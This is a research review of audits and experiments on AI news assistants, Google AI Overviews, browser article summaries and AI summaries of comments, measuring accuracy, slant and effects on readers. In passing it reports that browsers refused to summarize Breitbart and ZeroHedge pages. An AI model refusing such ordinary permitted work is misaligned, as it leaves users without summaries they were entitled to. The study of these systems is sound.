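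Gemini accounts for much of the 45% overall rate of significant problems. It had such problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34%. Its main fault was sourcing, with 42% of its answers having no link to any specific page. Apart from quotations, serious factual errors were least common in Gemini's answers, at 14%, compared with 16% to 20% for the other three. Missing links are a real failing because readers need links to check claims, but an answer counted in the 45% isn't necessarily false.

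The wording of the questions may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse. Each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few readers would type. The EBU researchers suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to its reporting. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants.

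The BBC had run a similar audit on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers given to the BBC that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, so chance probably doesn't explain a drop that large. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, while the second used free ones, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the organizers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking stories, which assistants handle badly. The share of answers with serious accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

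The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because assistants use their reporting and may take away their readers. The report calls for regulators to act and for publishers to have more control over their content. Two CBC/Radio-Canada newsrooms took part, and the broadcaster is suing OpenAI. However, the project teams rechecked every significant problem journalists had marked, which should have removed some false alarms, and the published examples are specific enough for outsiders to check.

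A bigger weakness is that the result depends on how each journalist distinguished significant problems from minor ones. The rate of significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of this variation may reflect small samples, since each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and the assistants may be worse in some languages. But the researchers acknowledge that differences in strictness probably contributed. The published method includes no measure of how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

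### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

The broadcasters considered testing AI Overviews too, but Google often didn't show one for questions about current news. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026 to measure how often overviews appear. Google showed one for 13.7% of all the searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and 7.5% of those about politics. Google's stated policy is to be cautious with sensitive topics, so it makes an editorial decision when it chooses whether to show an overview.

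The researchers collected 7,583 overviews and the pages they cited. The model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into single claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. This produced labels for 98,020 claims.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
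| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The 11.0% of claims counted as unsupported are those with any of the last three labels. The paper calls omission "the dominant failure mode", meaning that the overview makes a claim that is missing from its sources. For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of the cited pages mentioned. Most researchers would call such a claim unverifiable. The audit didn't measure what Google's summaries leave out.

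The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers didn't collect posts from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If such posts supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because a claim supported by a post can still contradict another cited page. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because the pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. But the measured rate could also be too low, because in a sample of 100 overviews, the model missed about 17% of the facts when it split the text into claims, and nobody checked those facts against the sources.

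The labels seem reliable. Two human annotators, one of them the paper's first author, agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's labels after resolving disagreements between themselves. The team works at a university and has no obvious stake in the result.

The audit provides less evidence about news than its size suggests, because sports made up 51% of the searches and only 162 overviews were about politics. The cited pages supported 93.7% of the claims in the politics overviews, one of the highest rates of any topic.

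Xu and colleagues also examined the sampling step. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the top three links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, 0.75 compared with 0.74, so someone who normally opens one of the first few results doesn't get more credible sources from the overview. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page.

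*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a later audit of the same product, seems to contradict these results. It tested 3,474 overviews on medical questions and estimated that the cited text supported only 56.7% of the statements that could be scored, with a wide margin of error from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues had found 94.8% for health topics, but they based that figure on only 74 overviews.

The gap probably arises mainly because the two studies checked different pages. The medical researchers compared each statement with the pages cited directly for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. Their test can therefore pass a true statement with the wrong link, which the medical researchers' test would fail. Another fifth of the medical statements were factual but had no citation. Patients who click the link beside a medical claim may often not find the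 claim there, even when another source in the same overview supports it.

### Browser summaries of news articles

Summarizing a page in a browser is an easier task, because the article is already on the screen. Xia and colleagues took 15,000 political articles from 15 American outlets and used a script to open each one in Chrome, Edge and Comet and request the standard summary. They kept the 13,777 articles for which all three browsers returned a valid summary, which gave them 41,331 summaries. On average, GPT-5.5 labeled 82.8% of a summary's sentences as supported by the article, 2.5% as contradicted by it and 14.7% as unverifiable.

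| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge was the most accurate per sentence, but Comet produced far more summaries with no errors. Either Comet's summaries have fewer sentences, or its errors are concentrated in fewer summaries. Accuracy hardly differed among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

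A contradiction rate of 2.5% sounds negligible, but the summaries that the researchers checked by hand had about ten sentences each. If errors were independent of each other, then

> chance of at least one contradiction = 1 − (1 − 0.025)¹⁰ ≈ 22%

or more than one summary in five. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower. Google's overviews show how large the difference can be. With 13 claims each and a failure rate of 11%, about 78% of them would contain an unsupported claim if errors were independent, but the actual share was 58%. The hand-checked browser sample gives a similar ceiling to the calculation. It had 19 contradicted sentences in 90 summaries, so at most 21% of the summaries contained one.

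Many of the contradictions were small. One summary stated that Donald Trump "has not attempted" to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley or her supporters, when, according to the article, he had made few attempts. Another summary gave the correct name of Anthony Fauci's book, but this counted as an error because the article had mistakenly used a chapter title.

The sample also included 144 unverifiable sentences. About a quarter of these were fairly harmless, because they added accurate background or used text from elsewhere on the page. The largest group, 40 sentences, misattributed information. One summary reported that "rights advocates and local officials" expected about 200 immigration agents to begin raids before dawn in Chicago, but those details came from a single advocate.

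Nine of the 880 sentences, or about 1%, made claims with no basis in the article, and the researchers stress how rare this is. However, each of the nine was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained an invented claim.

Xia and colleagues had public funding and declare no competing interests. Their model judge matched the final human labels for 94% of the sentences, though two people labeling the same sentences had agreed on only 87% before discussing them. People could therefore reasonably have labeled some borderline sentences differently.

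The choice of articles and summaries may matter more. The researchers dropped Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently refused to summarize pages from either site. They also excluded summaries that Chrome produced while a CAPTCHA, a test to prove that the visitor is human, was blocking the page. A script probably triggers these tests more often than a person does, but summaries written without access to the article could have been among the worst. The articles were between about eight months and two years old, so the results may not apply to breaking news.

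### Slant and emotion in browser summaries

Xia and colleagues also labeled the slant and emotion of each article and its summaries. The table shows how often summaries reduced a slant or emotion that the article had, and how often they introduced one that it lacked.

| Quality | Reduced | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Stance for or against a party | 33.0% | under 5% |
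| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The paper's own summary gives a rate of 2.6% for introduced ideological bias, which appears to be the average of the rates for shifts to the left and shifts to the right. With both directions counted, 5.3% of the neutral articles got a slanted summary.

Fear was the hardest emotion to remove and the easiest to add. In summaries whose tone had become more fearful, the researchers found that condensing had brought threats and criticism forward and weakened the hedges around them. For example, one article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it started, but the summaries put the outbreak first.

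Some of the apparent calming may be measurement error. The labels matched a human annotator's in 80% of cases for ideological bias and anger and 74% for fear. If the judge wrongly labels a calm article as angry and then labels its summary correctly, the summary seems to have removed anger that was never there. Such errors would inflate the figures for reduction, but they are unlikely to explain a 56% rate for anger when the rate in the other direction was only 2.3%.

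The most contentious result is that summaries toned down 41.2% of the articles favorable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those critical of them. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

Xia and colleagues think the articles themselves explain at least part of this. They read 20 articles with their summaries and found that praise usually depended on positive framing and selective quotation, which a summary can easily lose, while criticism was more often the substance of the article. They also found that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that mainly praised Republicans, so a summary could drop it too. This helps explain why there was no similar gap for Democrats. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, while only 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

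This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a close reading of only five articles of each kind. It also can't explain why browsers treated the same articles differently. Edge toned down 53% of the pro-Republican articles, Chrome 40% and Comet 31%. Edge also introduced its text as a "neutral" summary instead of a "concise" one for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers conclude that Edge may indeed be biased here.

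By their counts, articles critical of Republicans outnumbered favorable ones by five to one. The ratio was still about five to one in Comet's and Chrome's summaries, but it rose to seven to one in Edge's. For Democrats, the ratio of critical to favorable coverage fell in all three browsers, from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.6. Someone who read all these articles through Edge would therefore see noticeably less favorable coverage of Republicans than the outlets had published.

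### Six chatbots and the same day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could find facts in news that was only hours old. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. A model wrote five-option multiple-choice questions about details in the articles. Six chatbots with web search each answered all 2,100 questions.

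Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These are impressive results for same-day news, but the multiple-choice format helped. With web search turned off, the models still got 51% to 61% right, far above the 20% expected from guessing among five choices, so they could often infer the answer from the options. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day trial, which is closer to how people usually ask chatbots about the news, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

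Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the errors occurred because a chatbot found nothing relevant or relied on a different source about the same topic. These failures were worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language page that gave a range of 10% to 12%. The BBC's Hindi article had reported 7%. The scoring counts such an answer as wrong because it differs from the BBC's figure, whether or not the BBC's figure is more accurate.

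Four leading chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions about American and Canadian news, but their accuracy was much lower when a question contained a small false detail. On those questions, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of them, a higher share than Grok 4, but got fewer answers right.

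There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. First, Gemini 3 Flash, which led Grok 4 by less than a point to come first, also wrote the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that its own phrasing may have been easier for it. Second, the test was built on BBC articles, which the BBC forbids AI companies to collect without permission, so companies that comply are at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The broadcasters avoided this problem in their audit by lifting the blocks on collecting their articles.

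### Tests published since August 2026

Newer tests have mostly examined whether products repeat false claims rather than whether they summarize faithfully. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the generated summaries above search results did worse.

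This result looks much better for chatbots than the result of the February test of false premises. A likely reason is that well-known propaganda attracts fact checks, which a chatbot can find, while nobody had debunked the small errors that the February researchers invented. NPR had also taken part in the broadcasters' audit, so the fact that it published a result this favorable to chatbots is some evidence that a broadcaster can judge them fairly.

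But fact checks don't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation before and after it published articles correcting the claims. It has since started a regular benchmark, whose first report is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* describes ten weeks of tests on five models and reports persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. Repeated testing can catch answers that vary from day to day, which the broadcasters' single round could not.

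### Why the figures differ

The four main audits counted failures in different units, and this affects the results more than anything else. The last column of the table converts each result to the share of whole answers or summaries with at least one failure.

| Audit | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate | Whole texts with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four assistants | Answer a question | A serious problem of any kind | 45% of answers | 45% |
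| AI Overviews | Answer a search | A claim that the cited pages don't back | 11.0% of claims | 58% |
| Browser summaries | Condense an article | A sentence that the article doesn't fully support | 17.2% of sentences | 74% |
| Six chatbots | Choose one of five options | The wrong option | 12% of answers | 12% |

Counted this way, the browsers' summaries had failures more often than the assistants' answers. But much smaller problems counted as failures in the browsers' summaries, so the higher rate doesn't make them worse. One slightly overstated sentence was enough for a browser summary to fail, while the journalists' 45% for the assistants excludes minor problems. With those included, the assistants' figure is 81%, close to the browsers' 74%.

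Serious errors are harder to compare. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. In the hand-checked browser sample, at most 21% of summaries contained a contradiction, many of them trivial, and 10% contained an invented claim. Xia and colleagues write that their finding "revises the pessimistic picture" from earlier audits. It probably does, but by much less than comparing 2.5% with 45% would suggest.

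A browser can be expected to make fewer serious errors because it doesn't have to search for a source, the step where most of the six chatbots' errors arose. It also can't cite the wrong page when it has only one. Sourcing was the most common serious problem in the assistants' answers, so an audit that leaves it out will show better results. Part of the gap may also be due to progress, since the assistants' answers date from mid-2025 and the other three audits from early 2026.

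Journalists and model judges also assess answers by different criteria. Copilot's answer to a BBC question about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. A model comparing the claim with the cited article would probably have marked it as supported, but a journalist knew that it was almost 20 years out of date.

Only the journalists' ratings for context could detect omissions. When Czech Radio asked what China exports, Copilot used an article about a debate between two opposing views but presented only one of them. Neither the AI Overviews audit nor the browser audit would have counted the missing view as a failure.

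## Experiments on readers and commenters

An audit can show that a summary leaves out one side of a debate, but not whether the omission changes what readers think. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a page. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the version they saw is the likely cause.

A summary can affect its readers in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman reads the Mill Street thread's Summary B, which describes the commenters as split. She may learn, for example, that disabled customers could struggle to reach the pharmacy. She may adopt the summary's stance and turn against the plan. She may also misjudge the commenters' opinions, concluding that they are evenly divided when six of the eight support the plan.

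Any of these can happen without the others. A reader who already knew about the pharmacy learns nothing from B but can still get the wrong idea of the thread. A supporter of the plan can learn about the pharmacy without changing her mind. An experiment that measures only opinions therefore can't show whether readers weighed new facts or followed what they took to be the majority.

### One-sided summaries of search results

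*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on stance. (This is not the team that audited Google's AI Overviews.) In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, of which four emphasized benefits, four harms, and four were neutral.

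About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. Because the comparison group could read everything in the summary for themselves, the experiment tested the effect of selection and emphasis.

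Participants then rated the topic on three six-point scales, such as from "harmful" to "beneficial." Those who had seen a summary of benefits were 0.38 of a point more favorable than the comparison group, and those who had seen a summary of harms were 0.40 of a point less favorable. To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them to a measure called d:

> d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

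The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Here it was about 1.5 points, so the effect size (d) of the benefit summaries was 0.38 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.25. If answers follow a bell curve, this means the average person who saw the summary was more favorable than about 60% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

That shift is small compared with the existing differences between people. But two groups who saw opposite summaries of the same results ended up almost 0.8 of a point apart, about half a standard deviation. This gap matters for a search engine because it selects the version everyone sees.

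The table gives d for all three outcomes. Positive numbers are shifts toward the summary's stance, and bold marks those that were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Benefit summary or none | Harm summary or none | Benefit summary at top or in middle | Harm summary at top or in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | **0.25** | **0.27** | 0.10 | **0.17** |
| Intention, such as to drink raw milk | 0.09 | **0.21** | 0.08 | 0.11 |
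| Support for a related policy | 0.04 | **0.23** | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The paper concludes that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but for intentions and policy support the evidence comes almost entirely from the summaries of harms. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant for any outcome, so the results do not show that warnings persuade people more than reassurance does.

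Placement affected only attitudes, which a summary at the top of the page influenced more than one in the middle. The averages imply an effect size (d) of 0.30 to 0.35 at the top and roughly 0.2 in the middle.

People spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups paid equal attention. But the pages with summaries had more text, so their readers probably skimmed or skipped some of the results. If so, part of the effect may have come from reading less of the results.

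The benefit summaries had more influence on people who said they knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. The first result is less certain than it looks, because participants rated their familiarity with the topic after seeing the page, and reading a summary may have made them feel better informed.

A shift in an average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured the two separately. They asked 304 people to rate their belief in a statement before and after reading an AI response, on a scale from 0% to 100% that excluded 50%. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone had the largest overall effect. Highly confident responses also shifted ratings but led to fewer reversals. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side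 it took. These were answers and comments, not summaries, but the results suggest that removing the hedges from a summary could move many readers a little without getting many of them to change sides.

### Summaries before and after product reviews

Wang and colleagues studied placement in more detail in their experiment on product reviews. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product from 1 to 5 after seeing its description, again after seeing either a summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other.

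The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each real Amazon summary by reversing its judgments by hand. For example, a camera's autofocus was "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other. They measured influence as how far a participant's rating moved toward the view expressed in a text immediately after the participant read it. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of the influence on attitudes for someone whose earlier rating was average.

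| Position of the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points |
| After the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

A negative summary that came first lowered ratings by about a point and a half on a five-point scale, five times as much as a positive one raised them. Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which bad reviews had more influence than good ones. The limits of the scale could be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Everyone had just read the seller's description, and a person who already rates a product 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point but down by three.

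The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved attitudes about twice as far as the summary did. A misleading summary may therefore do limited damage to people who go on to read the reviews, but those who stop at the summary don't have this protection.

Participants also seemed to underestimate how much the summaries influenced them. In about 28% of cases, the summary had moved a person's rating further than the reviews had, yet the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance." The opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5% of cases. But a review that confirms someone's opinion may be helpful without changing their rating, so the 28% probably includes people who knew what had influenced them.

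The effect sizes in the table are also a poor guide to the effects of Amazon's summaries, which tend to be more measured than these. The order effect is more likely to apply to Amazon, since its design can also put the summary before the reviews.

### Learning history from a slanted text

A series of experiments on history shows most clearly that learning from a text and adopting its stance are separate. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports what people learned, and *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports how people's opinions changed. Both papers appear to report the same main experiment, with 1,912 participants, the same two events and the same four versions of each text, so their results are not independent.

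The events were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests that began in 1968 and led American universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some participants read lightly edited Wikipedia articles about these events. Others read default, liberal or conservative texts of similar length written by GPT-4o. To produce the liberal and conservative texts, the researchers first gave the model survey answers typical of a liberal or a conservative.

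People who read the default AI text answered more factual questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia (d = 0.48). If scores were normally distributed, the average reader of the AI text would outscore about 68% of the Wikipedia readers. The benefit appeared at every level of income, education and digital literacy. It also appeared with the slanted texts, and readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than the rest.

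An earlier experiment with 193 people, which used an expert blog post as the human-written text, produced the same effect size (d). That comparison favored the AI because the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to include the information. The main experiment was fairer because its questions came from facts found in all the texts, although ChatGPT drafted those questions too.

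Because the texts were about equally long, brevity can't explain the gain. Karell and colleagues suspect that clarity does, and the AI texts tended to have shorter sentences. The result is good evidence that AI can explain an event clearly, but it doesn't show that people learn more from a summary than from a full article. The test also covered only facts that people had read minutes earlier. Research covered in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* compared summaries with people's own searching and found that the summaries left people with shallower knowledge.

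The same texts also shifted participants' opinions. After reading each one, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
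| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default text is the most interesting because nobody had asked for a slant. It was factually accurate, but its readers gave more liberal answers than the Wikipedia readers did. The difference was about half as large as it was for readers of the deliberately liberal text.

The effect is small, though. The paper describes the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. But the deliberately liberal text shifted all three groups. The evidence that an unintended slant changes opinions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that an intended one does.

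The comparison also can't show which text was slanted. Wikipedia's account might lean slightly to the right of a neutral account, if a neutral account exists, and Karell and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat Wikipedia's as unbiased.

### Misjudging what other people think

Unlike the experiments above, *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested the third effect, a mistaken idea of other people's opinions. The study used 144 participants and simulated discussion threads on political topics. It tested two kinds of AI summary, one that described the discussion in words and one that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

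CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, a seemingly machine-written review of the paper, adds details of the design. GPT-4.5 generated six Reddit-style threads, some civil and some toxic, whose commenters held strong opinions for or against the topic. The participants lived in the United States, saw the summary before the comments and had a fixed time to read.

Reading comments can pull people toward the majority's opinion, which psychologists call conformity. The percentages strengthened this pull beyond the effect of the comments alone. The written summaries weakened it. They made polarized threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

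The two results are consistent with each other if people move toward what they think the majority believes. On Mill Street, a percentage display would read "75% agree, 25% disagree", and an undecided reader would know which view most commenters held. Summary B calls the commenters "split", so it doesn't show her a majority to move toward.

The written summaries protected readers from conformity by giving them a false picture of the thread. The percentages can give an accurate picture, but readers may then treat a majority as a reason to agree.

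Even an exact percentage describes only the people who commented. Peters and Ziegele (2026) point out in *Through aggregation to deliberation?* that few users write comments, but many more read them and form opinions from them. Eight commenters on a news site aren't a representative sample of their town, but a reader who sees "75% agree" may apply the figure to all her neighbors, even if the count is accurate. A group could also deliberately raise the percentage by posting many comments.

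The experiment had only 144 participants, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. It also doesn't show what effect a more careful written summary would have. One that began "Six of the eight commenters support the plan" might remove the false balance, but it might also bring back some of the conformity.

### What people write after reading a summary

Summaries can also affect the discussion itself, because some of their readers go on to comment. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on interactive, simulated social media sites. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data.

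The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically increasing toxicity or negative emotion. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

Better comments and lower engagement may be connected. If a summary mainly discourages people who have little to add, the average comment will improve even though nobody writes a better one. A site owner would want to know whether this is happening or the summary is helping people argue well, which is more valuable than making casual commenters leave.

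A harmless explanation for the similarity to the summary is that people who know the main points of a discussion can address them instead of repeating old jokes. A more worrying one is that the summary narrows the discussion. If it mentions noise and the pharmacy, later commenters may argue about those and forget the café's takings. The next summary would then be based on a thread that the previous one had already shaped, and a point that the software left out once might not return. The experiments didn't test whether this feedback loop occurs.

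Peters and Ziegele were more optimistic about participation. In an experiment with 643 people, they tested summaries of arguments, opinions or facts as a feature for comment sections, though their focus was not AI. They expected summaries to reduce information overload and increase knowledge, and expected both changes to be associated with more willingness to comment and better comments. The results supported most of these hypotheses. The three kinds of summary had similar effects, except that people learned the most facts from summaries of facts.

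However, knowing more facts didn't directly make people more willing to comment. Text that is easy to read can make people feel they know a topic without giving them much understanding of it. A summary might therefore encourage people to join a discussion without preparing them any better for it.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about participation than about knowledge. The researchers assigned the summaries at random, but they couldn't randomly assign how overwhelmed people felt or how much they knew. People who feel less overwhelmed may be more willing to comment for other reasons, such as greater interest in the topic.

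Govers and colleagues found that neither kind of summary significantly changed people's willingness to engage, but the tone of the thread did, according to the CHI 2026 map. Heseltine and colleagues found a drop in engagement on interactive sites. That result deserves more weight than stated willingness, because saying you would comment takes less effort than commenting. For a forum owner who mainly wants more people to talk, a summary currently seems unlikely to help.

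### Headlines rewritten for the other side

*Can AI Debias the News?* tested whether readers were willing to consider a text's stance, which is different from adopting it. Republicans read opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, and rated how far they trusted each headline, whether it told the whole story and whether they were open to its perspective.

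In the first experiment, 176 conservatives each rated ten headlines, some original and some in which OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The researchers had picked the ten headlines that other conservatives trusted least out of twenty. One was "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". The model replaced "attack" with "criticism" and "license" with "permission".

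These changes had no effect on any of the ratings. A separate group who compared the versions side by side saw only a small difference, rating the originals 63 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias and the new versions 59.

In the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences and had instructions to use "a conservative communication style". The headline about the Civil Rights Act now described Trump's order as "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the subheading presented it as an effort to simplify hiring regulations that could lead to discrimination. Conservatives found the rewritten headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals didn't react against the changes.

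This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to read beyond their own side. But the rewrite changed the original claim. MSNBC's writer asserted that the order would make discrimination easier, while in the new headline this is only what some people think. The rewrite also includes a purpose, simplifying regulations, that isn't in the original headline or subheading. A strict check against that text might mark it as unverifiable, even though the instructions prohibited new facts.

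Some of the extra trust may therefore come from weakening the argument rather than presenting it more fairly. An editor at MSNBC could reasonably object that conservatives had become more open to something the network's writer didn't say. The experiment also measured openness to an opinion, not agreement with it, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the order.

The researchers repeated both experiments with simulated readers, giving language models the characteristics of the human participants. In the first experiment, all six models responded to the milder words, which had made no difference to real people. In the second, three of the six predicted a negative reaction from liberals that didn't occur. A company that tests new headlines on simulated readers could easily approve changes that have no effect on real readers and reject ones that work.

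### What the comparison groups read

Whether a summary seems helpful or harmful depends on what people would otherwise have read. The experiments differ in what they compare summaries with, and few make the most obvious comparison, between people who read only the summary and people who read the whole source.

| Experiment | What the summary or rewritten text was compared with | Could its readers also see the source? |
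|---|---|---|
| Search results (Xu, Dash and colleagues) | The same results without a summary | Yes |
| Discussion threads (Govers and colleagues) | The same comments without a summary | Yes |
| Product reviews (Wang and colleagues) | Four reviews, shown before or after the summary | Yes, before or after it |
| Historical events (Karell and colleagues; Shu and colleagues) | A human-written text of similar length | No |
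| Headlines (*Can AI Debias the News?*) | The original headline and subheading | No |

The search and thread experiments measure what happens when a company adds a summary to a page that people still read. They may underestimate a summary's influence on someone who reads nothing else. The history experiments compare texts of the same length by two writers, so they provide little evidence about what readers lose when a text is shortened.

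The product experiment comes closest to making the missing comparison. By the second rating, half the participants had seen only a summary and half only reviews. In the researchers' model, a summary alone moved attitudes about 0.9 of a point toward its verdict, and the reviews moved them about one point. A summary can therefore be nearly as persuasive as the texts it replaces. But people read only four reviews, all positive or all negative, whereas a real product might have hundreds that disagree. The buyer experiment described earlier also compared summaries with original reviews, but it used only summaries that were more positive than the reviews.

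In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the summary's stance. They told GPT-4o to mention only harms, reversed Amazon's verdicts by hand or asked for a conservative history. This is a sensible way to test whether a slant can influence people, but it doesn't show how much influence ordinary summaries have, which also depends on how often they are so one-sided. The researchers didn't choose a stance for the default history texts, and the effect of those texts on opinions was among the smallest.

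The pages were simulations too. The search results had invented web addresses and no working links, so participants could not check a claim by opening a page, which would tend to exaggerate a summary's influence. Paying participants to look at the screen would tend to do the same, because real users may ignore a summary or never scroll down to it. On the other hand, people who search for raw milk because they are thinking of giving it to a child may care more about the answer than participants who were paid a dollar.

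Most participants saw a summary of a given topic once and answered questions in the same sitting. In the search experiment, the typical participant finished in under five minutes. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation might disappear by the next day, or it might grow if the person saw similar summaries every week. An experiment that measures opinions only once can't show whether either would happen.

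## Field studies of discussions that carry automated summaries

Field studies can test whether the effects found on simulated pages also occur when people use a real website. However, the company running the site usually decides which discussions get a summary, so researchers have to find a fair comparison instead of creating one by random assignment.

### The tone of Weibo's hashtag summaries

In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Anna Yan Liu and Maggie Mengqing Zhang measured how tone changed at each step of a working summarizer. They started with 11,628 hashtags from Weibo's list of trending searches in November 2024. For 2,421 of them, they collected the summaries and the 22,172 posts that Weibo's system had used to write them. They also collected 644,485 posts that carried the same hashtags within three days of the last day each hashtag trended.

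A small language model then scored the tone of every text, mostly between −2 (negative) and 2 (positive).

| Texts | Average tone | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | – |
| Posts picked for the summaries | 0.45 | +0.06 |
| Summaries | 1.04 | +0.59 |

The summaries were 0.65 points more positive than the discussions, and about nine tenths of that shift arose in the writing step.

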